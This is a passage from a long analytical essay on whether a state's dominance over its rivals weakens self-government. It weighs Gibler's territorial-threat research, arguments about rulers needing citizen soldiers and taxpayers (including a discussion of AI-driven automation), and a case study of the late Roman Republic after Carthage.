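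The second step is a larger army, because holding land takes many soldiers, who may stay near the disputed border for years. According to the same posts, a dispute over homeland territory led the average country to add more than 100,000 troops at once, after controls for wealth, population and other factors. These increases were associated with a 20 to 30 percent rise in state repression over the three years after the dispute. Troop increases must vary widely around that average, because 100,000 soldiers would be a modest addition to the Chinese army and more than many small countries could raise.

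In the third step, the opposition rallies to the leader. Voters who feel under attack do not want to hear dissent, and a party that criticises the government risks looking treacherous. Gibler reports that since 1960 no non-democracy has had a significant, active opposition party while another state was targeting its territory. In democracies, too, the opposition tends to hold back until the public mood changes or more information comes out. Leaders use this time to remove veto players, the institutions and parties whose consent they need to change policy. His earlier article *Outside-In* (2010) describes this sequence, in which the opposition rallies before the leader centralises power.

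Gibler estimates that a rivalry over territory reduces the number of checks on the executive by more than 5 percent a year. His example is the dispute between China and Japan, lasting over fourteen years, over Manchukuo, the state Japan set up in Manchuria. At 5 percent a year, compounded, a government would lose 51 percent of its checks in fourteen years. Such a gradual decline resembles executive aggrandizement more than a coup.

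The rate can hardly apply everywhere. Rome and Carthage were rivals, on and off, for 118 years, and Hannibal's army spent about fifteen of them in Italy. Losing 5 percent a year for that long would have left Rome with less than 1 percent of its original checks, yet Polybius, who lived through the end of the rivalry, found those checks still working. Gibler's figure comes from modern states, and a republic with annual magistrates and a citizen army may lose its checks much more slowly. Gibler himself names a modern exception, India, which has stayed democratic through several wars over Kashmir, and contrasts it with Pakistan, where the army has usually stood behind the government.

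External threats also unite people less reliably than the theory requires. Galindo-Silva (2020), in *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity*, points out that many countries respond to foreign conflict with factional politics, and often with destructive civil wars. In his model, domestic groups do not always share an interest in fighting the enemy. A group that expects its rivals to control the army afterwards, for instance, has reason to hesitate before paying for it. This counts against Sallust at least as much as against Gibler, because both assume that a serious external threat brings people together.

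### What the statistics compare

Gibler says in his introduction that he offers a theory of centralisation, not of democratisation or democratic stability. *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, a later study by Karreth, Tir and Gibler, directly examines whether democracies survive. It covers all democracies with contiguous neighbours from 1946 to 2016 and gives each a continuous score for latent threat, the danger of losing territory even when nobody is fighting over it. Democracies under high threat failed at higher rates. The result held after the researchers accounted for other common causes of failure and for uncertainty in the threat scores, and their brief case histories also support it.

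Democracy does not seem to be what makes borders safe. Gibler and Owsiak (2018) examined when states settled their borders and found little evidence that democracies were more likely to do so. Two neighbours were rarely both democracies before their first border agreement, and democracies were no better at keeping borders settled. This answers the most obvious objection to the claim that safe borders help produce democracy, but something else, such as a region's wealth or a great power that keeps order there, could still produce both.

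The finding that danger harms democracy is therefore fairly solid. It is much harder to infer from it that dominance protects democracy, because most safe democracies are not dominant. New Zealand is safe because it is remote, and other countries are safe because they and their neighbours no longer dispute their borders. Such countries can stay safe with small armies. A dominant state may be safe only because its army is stronger than everyone else's, and then it cannot cut that army to the modest size Hamilton had in mind without giving up its dominance. Britain after 1815 partly avoided this problem by relying on its navy, which was of little use for occupying inland towns.

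The records also contain almost no dominant states. If the United States became dominant in 1991, the sample, which ends in 2016, contains 26 country-years of dominance by a democracy, all of them American. Karreth and colleagues could not have estimated the effect of supremacy from one country whose democracy did not break down.

Supremacy made little difference to the territorial threat facing the American homeland, the factor in Gibler's theory. He calls the United States a "virtual island" with oceans and friendly neighbours, and it had been one for generations before the Soviet Union fell. His theory therefore gives little reason to expect American institutions to loosen in 1991, and any loosening would need another explanation. Rome is a better test because victory over Carthage removed an enemy that had invaded Italy. If Gibler is right, Roman politics should have become more open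 afterwards and commanders less powerful.

Gibler also has some evidence on the same states before and after they became safe. He and Tir found that democratisation became likely in states that had settled their borders through peaceful transfers of territory, provided they had enough wealth or the other usual conditions. But a state that becomes safe through negotiation has not recently won a war, and its generals are unlikely to be national heroes. Japan, another of his examples, is even less like a victorious state, because it became a safe democracy after losing a war, when the American occupation broke the political power of its army and emperor.

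In 2012 Gibler also made a forecast about China, a rising power. Russia was becoming less of a threat to it, and its other neighbours posed few serious challenges to its core territory. He suggested that this would encourage decentralisation at home and might favour democracy "eventually". The early evidence goes against the forecast, since China abolished the term limits on its presidency in 2018. A defender could fairly reply that the border dispute with India remains unsettled, or that six years is too short a wait.

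### Armies and powers that outlast the enemy

Even if danger explains why power became concentrated, power may stay concentrated after the danger has passed. Gibler writes in his chapter *Territorial threats, standing armies, and state repression* that once a threat subsides, the surplus soldiers can support the elites in power by suppressing challengers, and that the possibility of a crackdown deters opposition. He also writes that the powers leaders acquire in a crisis tend to persist.

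States usually become dominant by defeating strong rivals, so they reach supremacy with a wartime army, wartime taxes and an executive used to getting its way. This is a problem for anyone who hopes victory will restore the old constitution. The enemy's defeat removes the justification for these things, but the people whose careers depend on them remain. It may also remove the one force that could have punished a ruler for using the army against his own citizens, since a general with a hostile neighbour cannot safely move his best troops to the capital.

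Gibler argues that once a state's borders are secure, opinion eventually becomes more diverse, parties compete again and checks on the executive return. In his posts he gives a yearly rate for the loss of checks but none for their return. If they return much more slowly, a republic could spend decades of supremacy with a weakened legislature and a strong army, and an ambitious leader would need only one good opportunity to seize power. Whether it stays democratic through that period probably depends on early decisions about demobilising troops and repealing emergency powers, which historians can date.

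A dominant state may also seek new enemies. According to Gibler, a state that faces no threats to its territory is freer to fight abroad, because no neighbour can take advantage while its army is away. He gives the United States as an example. On his theory, such wars should do little harm to institutions, because they do not put home territory at risk and so do not trigger the public's demand for protection. Chalmers Johnson believed almost the opposite, that America's bases and distant wars were destroying its republic.

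Gibler and Johnson disagree over whether an inattentive public is a good sign. Writing on the day of the 2012 presidential election, Gibler observed that the candidates had barely debated foreign policy and that voters would not punish anyone for ten years of war in Afghanistan. He was inclined to think this healthy, because a public that follows foreign affairs closely is probably a frightened one. But when voters ignore a war, a president can run it with little supervision, and the secrecy and spending Johnson complained of do not require public fear. Gibler's evidence shows that frightened citizens hand over power, but it is less informative about the power officials accumulate when the public is not paying attention.

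A government that wants the benefits of public fear may not be able to create that fear by starting a dispute. Gibler and two colleagues used surveys of more than 80,000 people in 43 countries to study how territorial conflict affected the way people identified themselves. Most people identified with the nation when another state had targeted their country, but people in countries that had started the dispute were more likely to identify with their own ethnic group. A dominant state that attacks its neighbours in the hope of uniting its citizens might therefore divide them, and would do better with an enemy that citizens believe can attack them at home.

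## The view that rulers' need for their citizens decides

Supporters of a third view argue that ordinary citizens gain political rights when rulers need many of them to fight, work and pay taxes, and keep those rights for as long as the need lasts. On this view, dominance over rivals harms self-government if it lets rulers do without their citizens, and otherwise changes little.

This view explains a case that fits poorly with Sallust's account. The plebeians who withdrew from early Rome were also its infantry, and Rome still had hostile neighbours, so their protest worked as a soldiers' strike. The view also differs from Hamilton's. He expected danger to raise soldiers above citizens, which is plausible when soldiers are a separate profession, but when citizens do the fighting, danger makes them more important.

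### The bargain between rulers and soldiers

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth make the fullest case for this view in *Forged Through Fire*, a history of war and government that begins with ancient Athens. They argue that governments desperate for manpower have to listen to people they would otherwise ignore. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, kings who bought guns and hired soldiers needed money, so they had to share decisions with the owners of wealth and, in more extreme cases, with the men who supplied the labour.

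On this account, the modern democratic republic came from wars that required both money and men. It rests on a coalition in which the poor have the vote and the rich keep their property. *Forged Through Fire* (2017), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the book of the same name, quotes a passage on whether that coalition will hold if the masses matter less to defence.

The bargain took different forms in Athens and Rome. NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, a profile of Ferejohn, says that Athens gave full citizenship to only about 12 percent of its population and relied on its navy and allies, while Rome kept widening citizenship to fill a large infantry. Blair, in *From Republic to Empire*, applies the argument to supremacy, claiming that victory over Carthage meant rich Romans no longer depended on ordinary ones for wealth or power.

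### The citizen's choice and the ruler's

A ruler in the middle of a war has every reason to promise his soldiers the vote, but it is less clear why he would keep his word afterwards. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, built a model to explain this. A rich minority governs, and its conscript army wins only if the citizens fight hard. Officers catch some of the men who hold back, and the state cuts those men off from its benefits for good. A citizen therefore fights if

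*chance of being caught × present value of what he would lose ≥ cost of fighting*

The rich compare what their own income will be worth in two cases:

*concede nothing and lose: this year's income + later income minus the enemy's share*

*promise democracy and win: this year's income + later income minus democratic taxes*

Rulers can choose democracy only if the citizens believe their promise of it. A third option is to promise benefits without the vote, but the citizens have to believe that promise too.

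In an invented example of how this works, a fifth of the people are rich and earn 100 a year each, while the rest, the citizens, earn 25 each. Everyone values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, so an income of 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 9 today. A democracy would tax all incomes at 40 percent and share the money equally, giving each person 16. A rich person would then have 76 a year and a citizen 31. Each war lasts a year and is followed by a year of uneasy peace, after which there is a 50 percent chance of another war. If no war comes, the risk falls to 5 percent a year.

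Suppose fighting is as bad for a citizen as losing 45, and a shirker has a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing what the state offers him. If the state offers 16 a year, losing it would cost him 144 in present value, but not fighting in later wars would spare him about 51, leaving a net loss of about 93. His expected loss from shirking is half of that, about 47, which is slightly more than 45, so he fights. If the state offered only 14 a year, the expected loss would be about 38 and he would not fight.

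If defeat would cost the rich 20 percent of their income, losing is worth 820 to them (100 + 9 × 80) and democracy only 784 (100 + 9 × 76), so they would rather lose. If defeat would cost them 60 percent, losing is worth 460, so they want the citizens to fight. Whether they can persuade the citizens to fight depends on what the rich would gain by breaking their promise once peace returns. If they broke it, the citizens would not fight in the next war, and the state would lose.

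| Income lost in a defeat | Value to the rich of keeping the promise | Of breaking it just after the war | Of breaking it in settled peace | What the rich concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 760 | 894 | 944 | Nothing |
| 60% | 760 | 682 | 832 | The vote |
| 90% | 760 | 522 | 749 | Benefits without the vote |

In the middle row, the rich would keep a promise just after the war, while another war still looks likely, but they would stop making yearly payments once peace had settled. The citizens foresee this and will not fight for a promise of payments alone. Handing over the vote straight after the war solves the problem, because the rich then no longer decide whether the payments continue. In the bottom row, the rich would lose so much in a defeat that they would keep paying even in settled peace, so they can buy loyalty without giving up power. Ticchi and Vindigni prove the general result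 that an intermediate threat produces democracy when fighting is burdensome enough for the citizens.

If the threat disappears, breaking the promise is worth 1,000 to each rich person and keeping it is worth 760, so an oligarchy that has become unrivalled concedes nothing. A republic that is already democratic stays democratic in the model only by assumption, because the rich can never take power back once they have given it up. Without that assumption, each rich person would gain 24 a year by ending democracy, or 240 in all, and with the threat gone would not have to fear that resentful soldiers might lose the next war. Democracy would then depend on other obstacles to ending it, such as courts, the risk of revolt, and the need for workers and taxes.

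Germany is the historical case that best fits Ticchi and Vindigni's argument. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its government abolished serfdom and introduced conscription, and in the 1880s Bismarck added sickness, accident and old-age insurance. All German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but Prussia's three-class voting system kept real power with landowners and industrialists until the end of the First World War. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute this to Germany's exposed position, and argue that Britain and the United States, which were better protected by the sea, had to offer the vote.

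France fits less well. It shared a land border with Germany and lost a war to Germany in 1871, yet by 1875 it had adopted universal conscription and a democratic constitution. Ticchi and Vindigni do not separately measure how much each country stood to lose, so it is too easy to call a threat intermediate after seeing that democracy followed.

### Weapons and the number of soldiers

If rights depend on rulers' need for their citizens, they should change with military technology. Athens needed its poorer citizens to row its warships. Medieval lords who fought as heavy cavalry did not need large numbers of peasants, and Ferejohn and Rosenbluth think gunpowder ended this arrangement because it required large infantries. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about drones and political power, points out that pikes, longbows and guns had convincingly beaten the mounted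 knight by about 1500, but democracy did not follow for centuries.

Army sizes help explain the delay. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. In an average year of war, these states had 1.6 to 1.8 percent of their people under arms in each of the first three centuries, and 3.4 percent in the twentieth. Before railways, armies mostly had to feed themselves from the land they crossed, and an army of several million men would have starved. Gunpowder made infantry more useful, but states could still fill their armies with poor men and foreigners.

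Onorato and colleagues date the change to 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war. After that year, armies at war were on average about 2 million men larger, mostly because of the two world wars. Armies did not grow comparably after the French Revolution of 1789, though it is famous for introducing the nation in arms. Armies shrank again after 1970, when cruise missiles and other precision weapons let states strike from a distance. The evidence that missiles caused this decline is weaker than the evidence on railways, because the states that acquired missiles may have differed in other ways.

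The dates of universal suffrage fit this view fairly well. On Ticchi and Vindigni's list, Austria, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands adopted it in 1918 or 1919, and France and Italy in 1946. But Sweden and the Netherlands stayed neutral in the First World War, as did Denmark and Norway, which adopted it in 1915 according to the list. Their governments may have wanted loyal conscripts in case the war reached them, or been responding to their own labour movements and to events in neighbouring countries.

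### What the bargain leaves unexplained

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the bargain on countries that had not yet given all men the vote, using records that begin in 1817. Without conscription, a country had about a 1.5 percent chance each year of extending the male vote to poorer groups, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. Over a four-year war, the chance would be about 40 percent with conscription and 6 percent without. The sample contains only 47 extensions, but the result held in several checks, including one that controlled for fixed differences between countries.

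The same study found no sign that conscription helps democracies survive or protects them from coups. Conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973, and Argentina had several coups while it had conscription. The evidence that rulers' need for their citizens helps people gain the vote is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps them keep it, and keeping it is what matters in a republic that has just lost its rivals. Supporters can reply that conscription is a narrow measure of this need, since a state with a volunteer army still depends on its people's work and taxes.

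Dictators have also raised mass armies. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth attribute the enormous armies of Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Communist China to fear, promised benefits and national pride. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that rulers with conscript armies provided public goods, took less for themselves and taught their people to feel like one nation. So a ruler who needs people must give them some reason to cooperate, but it need not be the vote. This reply saves the theory but weakens it, because a theory that allows votes, pensions, patriotism or terror predicts little unless it also specifies when each will occur. Ticchi and Vindigni at least try to specify this. It also matters who needs the soldiers, since Rome's landless recruits bargained with their generals.

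Many people won the vote in other ways. *Conquered or Granted?*, Adam Przeworski's worldwide study of suffrage, finds that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to the threat of revolution, and to women for electoral reasons. Ingesson and colleagues used suffrage data from Przeworski and his collaborators, so the two findings probably describe causes that can operate together. They also found no link between conscription and extensions of the vote to women alone, as one would expect if rulers granted the vote in return for military service.

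Ticchi and Vindigni reply that women's factory work was part of the war effort, and that President Wilson asked the Senate to pass women's suffrage on those grounds in 1918. Their argument is reasonable for the United States and Britain, but New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without such a war.

The history of Black Americans offers evidence for and against this view. Republicans argued that Black soldiers had earned the vote in the Civil War, and the Fifteenth Amendment followed. By the early 1900s, Southern states had taken the vote away from most Black men. This fits the theory, because the army no longer urgently needed them. Black Southerners regained the vote mainly through court cases, protest and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Black Americans' service in the Second World War helped, but it is hard to see the Act as something a ruler granted in return for soldiers.

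Rights often outlast the need that produced them. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. One explanation, from Ticchi and Vindigni's model, is that people accept the vote in return for fighting because it is hard to take back. Another is that both governments still needed citizens as workers and taxpayers. The two explanations predict different outcomes only when a state can do without workers as well as soldiers, and no large democracy has yet been in that position.

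### An unrivalled state that can automate

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, considers what would happen if AI put a state in that position. The paper reviews the literature on why democracies arose and lasted, then examines which of those reasons would survive large-scale automation. Rulers shared power partly because they needed soldiers, tax revenue and educated workers. Automated weapons would reduce the need for soldiers, and workplace automation the need for a large skilled population. Von Knebel notes that AI development still depends on scarce human talent, though the sources for this claim date from 2020 and 2023, and the work takes only a small part of the population.

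Von Knebel thinks taxes might continue to give citizens some influence. The amount of influence would depend on who earned the income. If machines produced most of it, a government could tax the machines' owners or own the machines itself, and wages would hardly matter to its budget. Von Knebel compares this future to the Gulf monarchies, whose oil wealth lets them provide services without sharing power, and thinks such autocracies might prove the most stable. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, but it still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

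Democracies have also lasted because they performed well. One study that von Knebel cites found that democratisation raised income per person by about 20 percent. Democracies have won a high share of their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully, and they have handled information better than central planners such as the Soviet Union's. Von Knebel expects AI to erode these advantages, for instance by letting a central government process far more data. Even without AI, dominance would weaken the protection these advantages give democracy, because that protection depends on having competitors. A ruler who abolished elections during the Cold War risked falling behind an enemy, but one without rivals could accept a poorer and worse-run country.

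An unrivalled government with an automated army and economy would still need its citizens not to rebel. Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagree about how much this need would protect citizens. One argues that no practical number of robots could secure a mine against a hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Von Knebel adds that cheap autonomous weapons might spread to ordinary people and make rulers wary of the public again, though the same weapons would reach terrorists. But a government that needs only obedience can get it through surveillance and fear, which work less well when the government needs effort from soldiers and engineers.

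On this view, a republic is most at risk when it becomes able to automate its army and economy, which may happen long before or after its last rival falls. A dominant state that still relied on its citizens' work and taxes should remain about as democratic as it was before. If it had automated both its army and its economy, its rulers would have little material reason to preserve democracy, which would then depend on existing courts, elections and habits. The theory doesn't predict how long these could hold, and von Knebel admits that modern democracy is too recent for the historical record to settle much. If they failed, the result would probably be executive aggrandizement or capture by a narrow elite, since people already in office could ignore voters without a military coup.

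## Rome after Carthage: did supremacy bring down the Republic?

Rome is a test case for all three views because it destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and came under an emperor in 27 BC. Sallust blamed the Republic's decline on the loss of a feared enemy, and Montesquieu blamed it on armies that spent years far from home. How much democracy Rome lost depends on how much power ordinary citizens had under the Republic, which historians have debated for forty years.

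### How much say Roman citizens had

The historian Fergus Millar thought Roman citizens had a great deal of power. In *The Crowd in Rome in the Late Republic*, he stresses that the Senate could not make laws. An officeholder who wanted one had to leave the Senate house and propose it to the people in the Forum, the city's main square. *The Roman Republic*, Hölkeskamp's (2000) critical review of the book, sets out the rest of Millar's case. Citizens elected more than fifty officeholders every year, and only citizens could pass binding laws, on anything from land to military commands. Politicians first had to argue for their proposals at open-air meetings. Millar concludes that Rome was a direct democracy. Hölkeskamp thinks the label obscures more than it explains, because it leaves out the informal hierarchies and shared values that shaped how people used these rights.

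Henrik Mouritsen replied to Millar by asking how many people could have turned up. According to *Plebs and Politics in Late Republican Rome* (2001), a review of Mouritsen's book, the old assembly ground held at most about 3,800 people and the Forum about 10,000. Even elections, which took place on a larger site, rarely drew more than 10,000. Millar puts the number of eligible voters in Cicero's time at nearly a million, so 10,000 was about 1 percent of them. They had to vote in person at Rome, and a labourer who came gave up a day's work. In the assembly that elected the consuls, citizens voted in groups. The rich had more groups than their numbers justified, and the voting often stopped before it reached the poor. Mouritsen thinks that until the later second century most voters were propertied men who wanted much the same things as the Senate.

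Yakobson, in *The People's Voice and the Speakers' Platform*, finds the turnout argument powerful but doubts that the assemblies were so compliant. In 232 BC Gaius Flaminius carried a controversial law that gave land to citizens. In 218 he supported a law restricting senators' sea trade, which made the nobility hate him and helped him win a second consulship. Mouritsen says the assemblies changed "almost overnight" after 133, and then passed laws against the Senate's vital interests almost as often as laws it approved. Yakobson thinks the change was more gradual, and sees no good reason to reject Polybius's description of Rome as a mixed constitution.

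On either account, ordinary citizens did not lose influence when Carthage fell. In 145, a year later, Gaius Licinius Crassus moved legislative voting into the Forum as a gesture of defiance towards the Senate. The assemblies then adopted the secret ballot for elections in 139, for most trials in 137 and for legislation in 131. Gibler's theory predicts this kind of opening in a state that has become safe, but Flaminius began his career while Carthage was still a great power, so safety can't be the whole explanation. For this test, Rome was a republic in which the people had real but limited power, which was growing when the violence began.

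### The order in which the checks failed

| Date (BC) | Event | Check that failed | Years after 146 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | Senators and their followers kill Tiberius Gracchus | A tribune's immunity from violence | 13 |
| 104–100 | Marius holds five consulships in a row | The limit on re-election | 42 |
| 91 | The Italian allies revolt | Peaceful reform through the assembly | 55 |
| 88 | Sulla's army captures Rome | The people's control over military commands | 58 |
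| 49 | Caesar invades Italy | The Senate's power to replace a governor | 97 |
| 27 | The Senate honours Augustus | Rivalry between officeholders | 119 |

On the military facts alone, 146 is probably too late a starting date for Roman supremacy. Rome had disarmed Carthage after the victory of 202, defeated the Seleucid king of Syria around 190 and broken Macedon in 168. After that, no state had much chance of beating Rome. Polybius originally planned to end his account of Rome's rise around this point. Counting from 168, the first political massacre came after 35 years and Augustus after 141 years.

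### Land, taxes and the killing of Tiberius Gracchus

Tiberius Gracchus proposed to take back public land that rich men held beyond the legal limit and divide it among poor citizens. When another tribune vetoed the bill, Gracchus persuaded the assembly to vote that tribune out of office, which had no clear precedent. Later in 133 BC he stood for a second term. Senators and their attendants, armed with clubs and the legs of broken benches, beat him to death, even though his office was supposed to protect him from violence. According to Plutarch, they also killed more than 300 of his followers. In 121 a consul with the Senate's backing had Gaius Gracchus and many of his supporters killed. The consul was later tried and acquitted.

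The traditional explanation for the Republic's fall begins with long wars that kept small farmers away from their fields. The rich bought up the farms and used prisoners of war to work them as slaves. The Oxford historian P. A. Brunt focused much of his work on the resulting misery. Duplá-Ansuategui (2025), in *Peter A. Brunt and the Social History of the Late Roman Republic*, reports Brunt's view that inequality and exploitation were common in antiquity, but that Rome stood out for "the enormity in the scale of both". Brunt considered Italy a slave economy from the end of the third century BC.

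Historians no longer accept much of the older account of the countryside. *Financing War in the Roman Republic* (Gauthier 2015) recounts that for several decades most scholars believed the population fell in the second century until too few citizens owned enough property to serve in the army. The census appears to support this view, falling from about 337,000 citizens in 164 to 318,000 in 136, but it then rose to 395,000 in 125. Births alone could not have increased the population by nearly a quarter in about a decade, so many men had probably avoided registering earlier, perhaps to escape the draft for an unpopular war in Spain.

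Santangelo, in *The Crisis of the Roman Republic*, a history of the debate, reports that archaeology and historical demography have radically changed historians' views, and that some scholars now deny there was an agrarian crisis. Estates grew much more in southern Etruria than in Campania or the Po valley. Santangelo also mentions William Harris's speculation that a growing population and a large supply of slaves together pushed down wages. On that account, population growth left the poor short of land, and conquest made things worse by bringing in slaves who competed with them for work.

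Politics also played a part. *Crisis of the Roman Republic*, an encyclopedia article, says that Rome stopped regularly founding colonies in 177 BC, for reasons historians still debate. Colonies had given land to poor citizens. The change came nine years before Rome defeated Macedon, so dominance can hardly explain it.

Supremacy had a clearer effect on taxes. After the victory over Macedon, Rome had so much treasure that in 167 it stopped collecting the *tributum*, the property tax that citizens had paid to finance its wars. Santangelo reports that James Tan reads the Gracchan period as the Republic's first imperial fiscal crisis and gives considerable weight to the end of this tax. This fits the view that rulers respect the citizens they need, because senators no longer had to ask citizens for money. But senators still needed soldiers, which gave citizens some leverage. In 151 and 138, tribunes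 imprisoned the consuls during disputes over the draft.

Empire also made the political conflict of 133 more serious. The king of Pergamum, a rich state in Asia Minor, had died and left his kingdom to the Roman people, which kings rarely do for a state that has equals. Gracchus proposed to spend the royal treasure on his settlers, which took control of money and foreign policy away from the Senate.

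The Marxist historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix, as Santangelo reports, suggested a more direct link: that from 133 BC the nobles used in Rome the repressive methods they had practised in the provinces. That may describe later decades, but the attack on Tiberius Gracchus in 133 is poor evidence for it, because the men who clubbed him and his supporters with bench legs seem to have been improvising.

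### A convenient story about decline

Andrew Lintott argued in 1972 that Romans began to explain their troubles by moral decline as a way of assigning blame for the killings of 133 BC. DeLong (2018) quotes his conclusion at length in *The rise of the Roman Empire was not due to wild dissipative partying*. Some Romans said that events had proved Scipio Nasica right to oppose destroying Carthage, because its fall had encouraged demagogues and would-be tyrants. Scipio Aemilianus could not say this, since he had destroyed the city himself. He disliked Greek luxury, so he blamed Gracchus's connections with Pergamum and the riches an earlier general, Manlius Vulso, had brought home from the East. Later writers copied both explanations, which had merged by Sallust's time.

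This explains why ancient accounts disagree about when the decline began. *Morals, Politics, and the fall of the Roman Republic* (1982) notes that Livy seems to accept 146 as the turning point but also dwells on Vulso's return in 187, when his army introduced luxuries such as pedestal tables and sideboards.

Family interest makes Lintott's argument more plausible. Scipio Nasica Serapio, the senator who led the attack on Gracchus, was the son of the man who had opposed destroying Carthage. The claim that Carthage's fall had bred tyrants would have made the father look wise and justified the son's attack as saving the state from one of them.

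A self-serving argument can still be true, and in the passage DeLong quotes, Lintott accepts that expansion had "divisive economic and political effects", among them fiercer competition within the governing class. He rejected combining wealth, new customs and political conflict into a single process called moral decline. Santangelo finds Lintott's account of the tradition's origins persuasive, if too deterministic. DeLong goes further than Lintott and calls the story a way for plutocrats and breakers of political norms to escape responsibility. The main consequence for testing the theory is that Sallust and his sources cannot be counted as independent evidence.

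### Marius and the landless soldier

In 107 BC the consul Gaius Marius needed men quickly for the war against Jugurtha and accepted volunteers without property. Textbooks long treated this as the moment when Rome replaced its citizen militia with an army of poor men who would follow any general who promised them land.

Specialists have largely abandoned that account. In *Collections*, a long post on why the "Marian reforms" are a myth, Devereaux (2023) relies heavily on a 2018 book by François Cadiou. Cadiou argues that Marius made an exception to the property requirement because he was in a hurry, and that Rome went on conscripting most of its soldiers. There is no evidence that Rome abolished the requirement. Many legionaries of the first century owned property, and some took slaves on campaign. When Cicero calls soldiers poor, he may mean only that they were much poorer than he was.

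Brunt's explanation of the Republic's fall is easier to defend than the textbook one because it depends less on whether recruits were destitute. He noticed that the settlers the Gracchi tried to help and the veterans of the next century were largely the same kind of people, countrymen who wanted a secure living from their own land. The Gracchi's supporters were unarmed and could save neither their leaders nor their farms, whereas the veterans had weapons and a commander who needed them. Cadiou plays down the veterans' demand for land, but this is the weakest part of his case, since men who already had small farms could still want more land.

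The soldiers depended on their generals partly because the Senate would not reward them itself. It could have used the revenues of the Mediterranean to do so, but it left the matter to whichever general was strongest. In AD 6 Augustus set up a treasury to pay discharge bonuses, funded by a gift of his own and new taxes, and the system lasted.

Marius's later career fits poorly with Sallust's account. The Cimbri and Teutones, peoples migrating from northern Europe, destroyed a Roman army at Arausio in southern Gaul in 105, killing 80,000 soldiers according to ancient writers. The alarmed Romans elected Marius consul five years running, although the law forbade even a second consulship. According to Santangelo, A. H. J. Greenidge ended the first volume of his history of the period with Marius's return to office because it showed that one man could override Roman law and custom in an emergency.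 The greatest danger Rome had faced since Hannibal had weakened a check on power, as Hamilton would have expected.

Sallust's account fits the next events better. Marius defeated the last of the Cimbri in 101. In 100 his ally Saturninus, helped by Marius's veterans, used violence to pass laws and win elections, until a mob killed him. But there had also been riots in 103, over the trial of a defeated general, while the Cimbri were still undefeated.

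### The Italians and Sulla's march

Rome's Italian allies supplied and paid for about half or more of its soldiers, yet they could not vote at Rome. In 91 BC the tribune Livius Drusus proposed to make them citizens. An unknown assassin killed him, and many of the allies revolted. An estimated 175,000 men fought for Rome and 130,000 against it, and perhaps 50,000 died on each side. Rome won largely by granting citizenship, through laws of 90 and 89, to loyal communities and to rebels who submitted.

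Rome had excluded the allies from citizenship long before it became supreme, but exclusion later put them at a greater disadvantage. After 167, Roman citizens no longer paid for the wars, while the allies went on paying for their own contingents. Citizens could also appeal against a magistrate who had them flogged, and the Gracchan land grants were for citizens. Giuseppe Micali, an early nineteenth-century Italian historian whom Santangelo discusses, thought the Romans had started treating the allies as foreign subjects once every enemy had fallen. This applies Sallust's theory to Italy, and it has some force here, because a Senate that still feared Hannibal would have found it risky to offend half its army.

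The settlement also fits the idea that people win rights when rulers need them to fight, or at least to stop fighting. The number of registered citizens rose from about 394,000 in 115 BC to about 900,000 in 70 BC. Rome was admitting hundreds of thousands of people to a republic whose checks were failing, and most of these new citizens lived too far away to vote.

In 88 the consul Sulla was besieging Nola in southern Italy with an army left over from this war. The Senate had given him the command against Mithridates, the king of Pontus on the Black Sea, who was overrunning Rome's possessions in Asia. A tribune, Sulpicius, persuaded the assembly to transfer the command to Marius. All but one of Sulla's senior officers refused to march on Rome, but his soldiers followed him. The Greek historian Appian says the soldiers expected a profitable campaign and feared that Marius would take other men.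 Their march reversed the assembly's vote, so citizens no longer controlled who commanded their wars.

Sulla's march doesn't fit the older theories well. Montesquieu blamed distant service, but Sulla's soldiers had been fighting in Italy. Sallust expected a dangerous enemy to unite Romans, and Mithridates was dangerous enough to take the province of Asia, where ancient writers say he had 80,000 Italians massacred. Yet the Romans fought each other over who would get to defeat him. Wealth explains the soldiers' motives better, since they could expect plunder from a rich and beatable enemy. Erich Gruen, in a later essay that Santangelo summarises, gives the Italian war much of the blame, because a generation of Romans had learned from it what they could achieve with political violence on a military scale.

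Sulla returned from the east with an army that had been abroad for four years, and captured Rome again in 82. This second march is much closer to Montesquieu's account. As dictator, Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and took away most of the tribunes' powers. The tribunes recovered those powers in 70. A historian looking only at events up to 69 might have concluded that the Republic had survived a military takeover and was recovering.

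### Money and long commands

After 70 BC, candidates competed with far larger sums than their grandfathers had. Mouritsen describes an organised trade in which a candidate promised money to a voting tribe, middlemen held it until the result came in, and distributors then paid it out. The laws against this were meant more to stop the richest men from outspending other nobles than to clean up elections. According to Cicero, the consular candidates of 54 BC borrowed so heavily that interest rates at Rome rose from 4 to 8 percent a year.

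Much of the money came from the provinces. The German historian Matthias Gelzer, whose argument Santangelo reports, thought that Roman governors stopped behaving as disciplined administrators after the war with Hannibal. Their subjects treated them as kings, and they brought their new expectations home. The problem was already serious before Carthage fell in 146. Rome passed a law against electoral bribery in 181 and set up a permanent court for extortion by governors in 149. A historian who dates supremacy from 202 can count both as early effects of it.

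The bribery of voters implies that their votes still counted. It also shows that the profits of empire reached ordinary citizens mainly as bribes, public entertainments and, later, free grain. Mouritsen notes that the city suffered food shortages about every four years, yet the poor did not get free grain until 58. Brunt suspected that hunger caused the street violence of the 50s more often than historians know.

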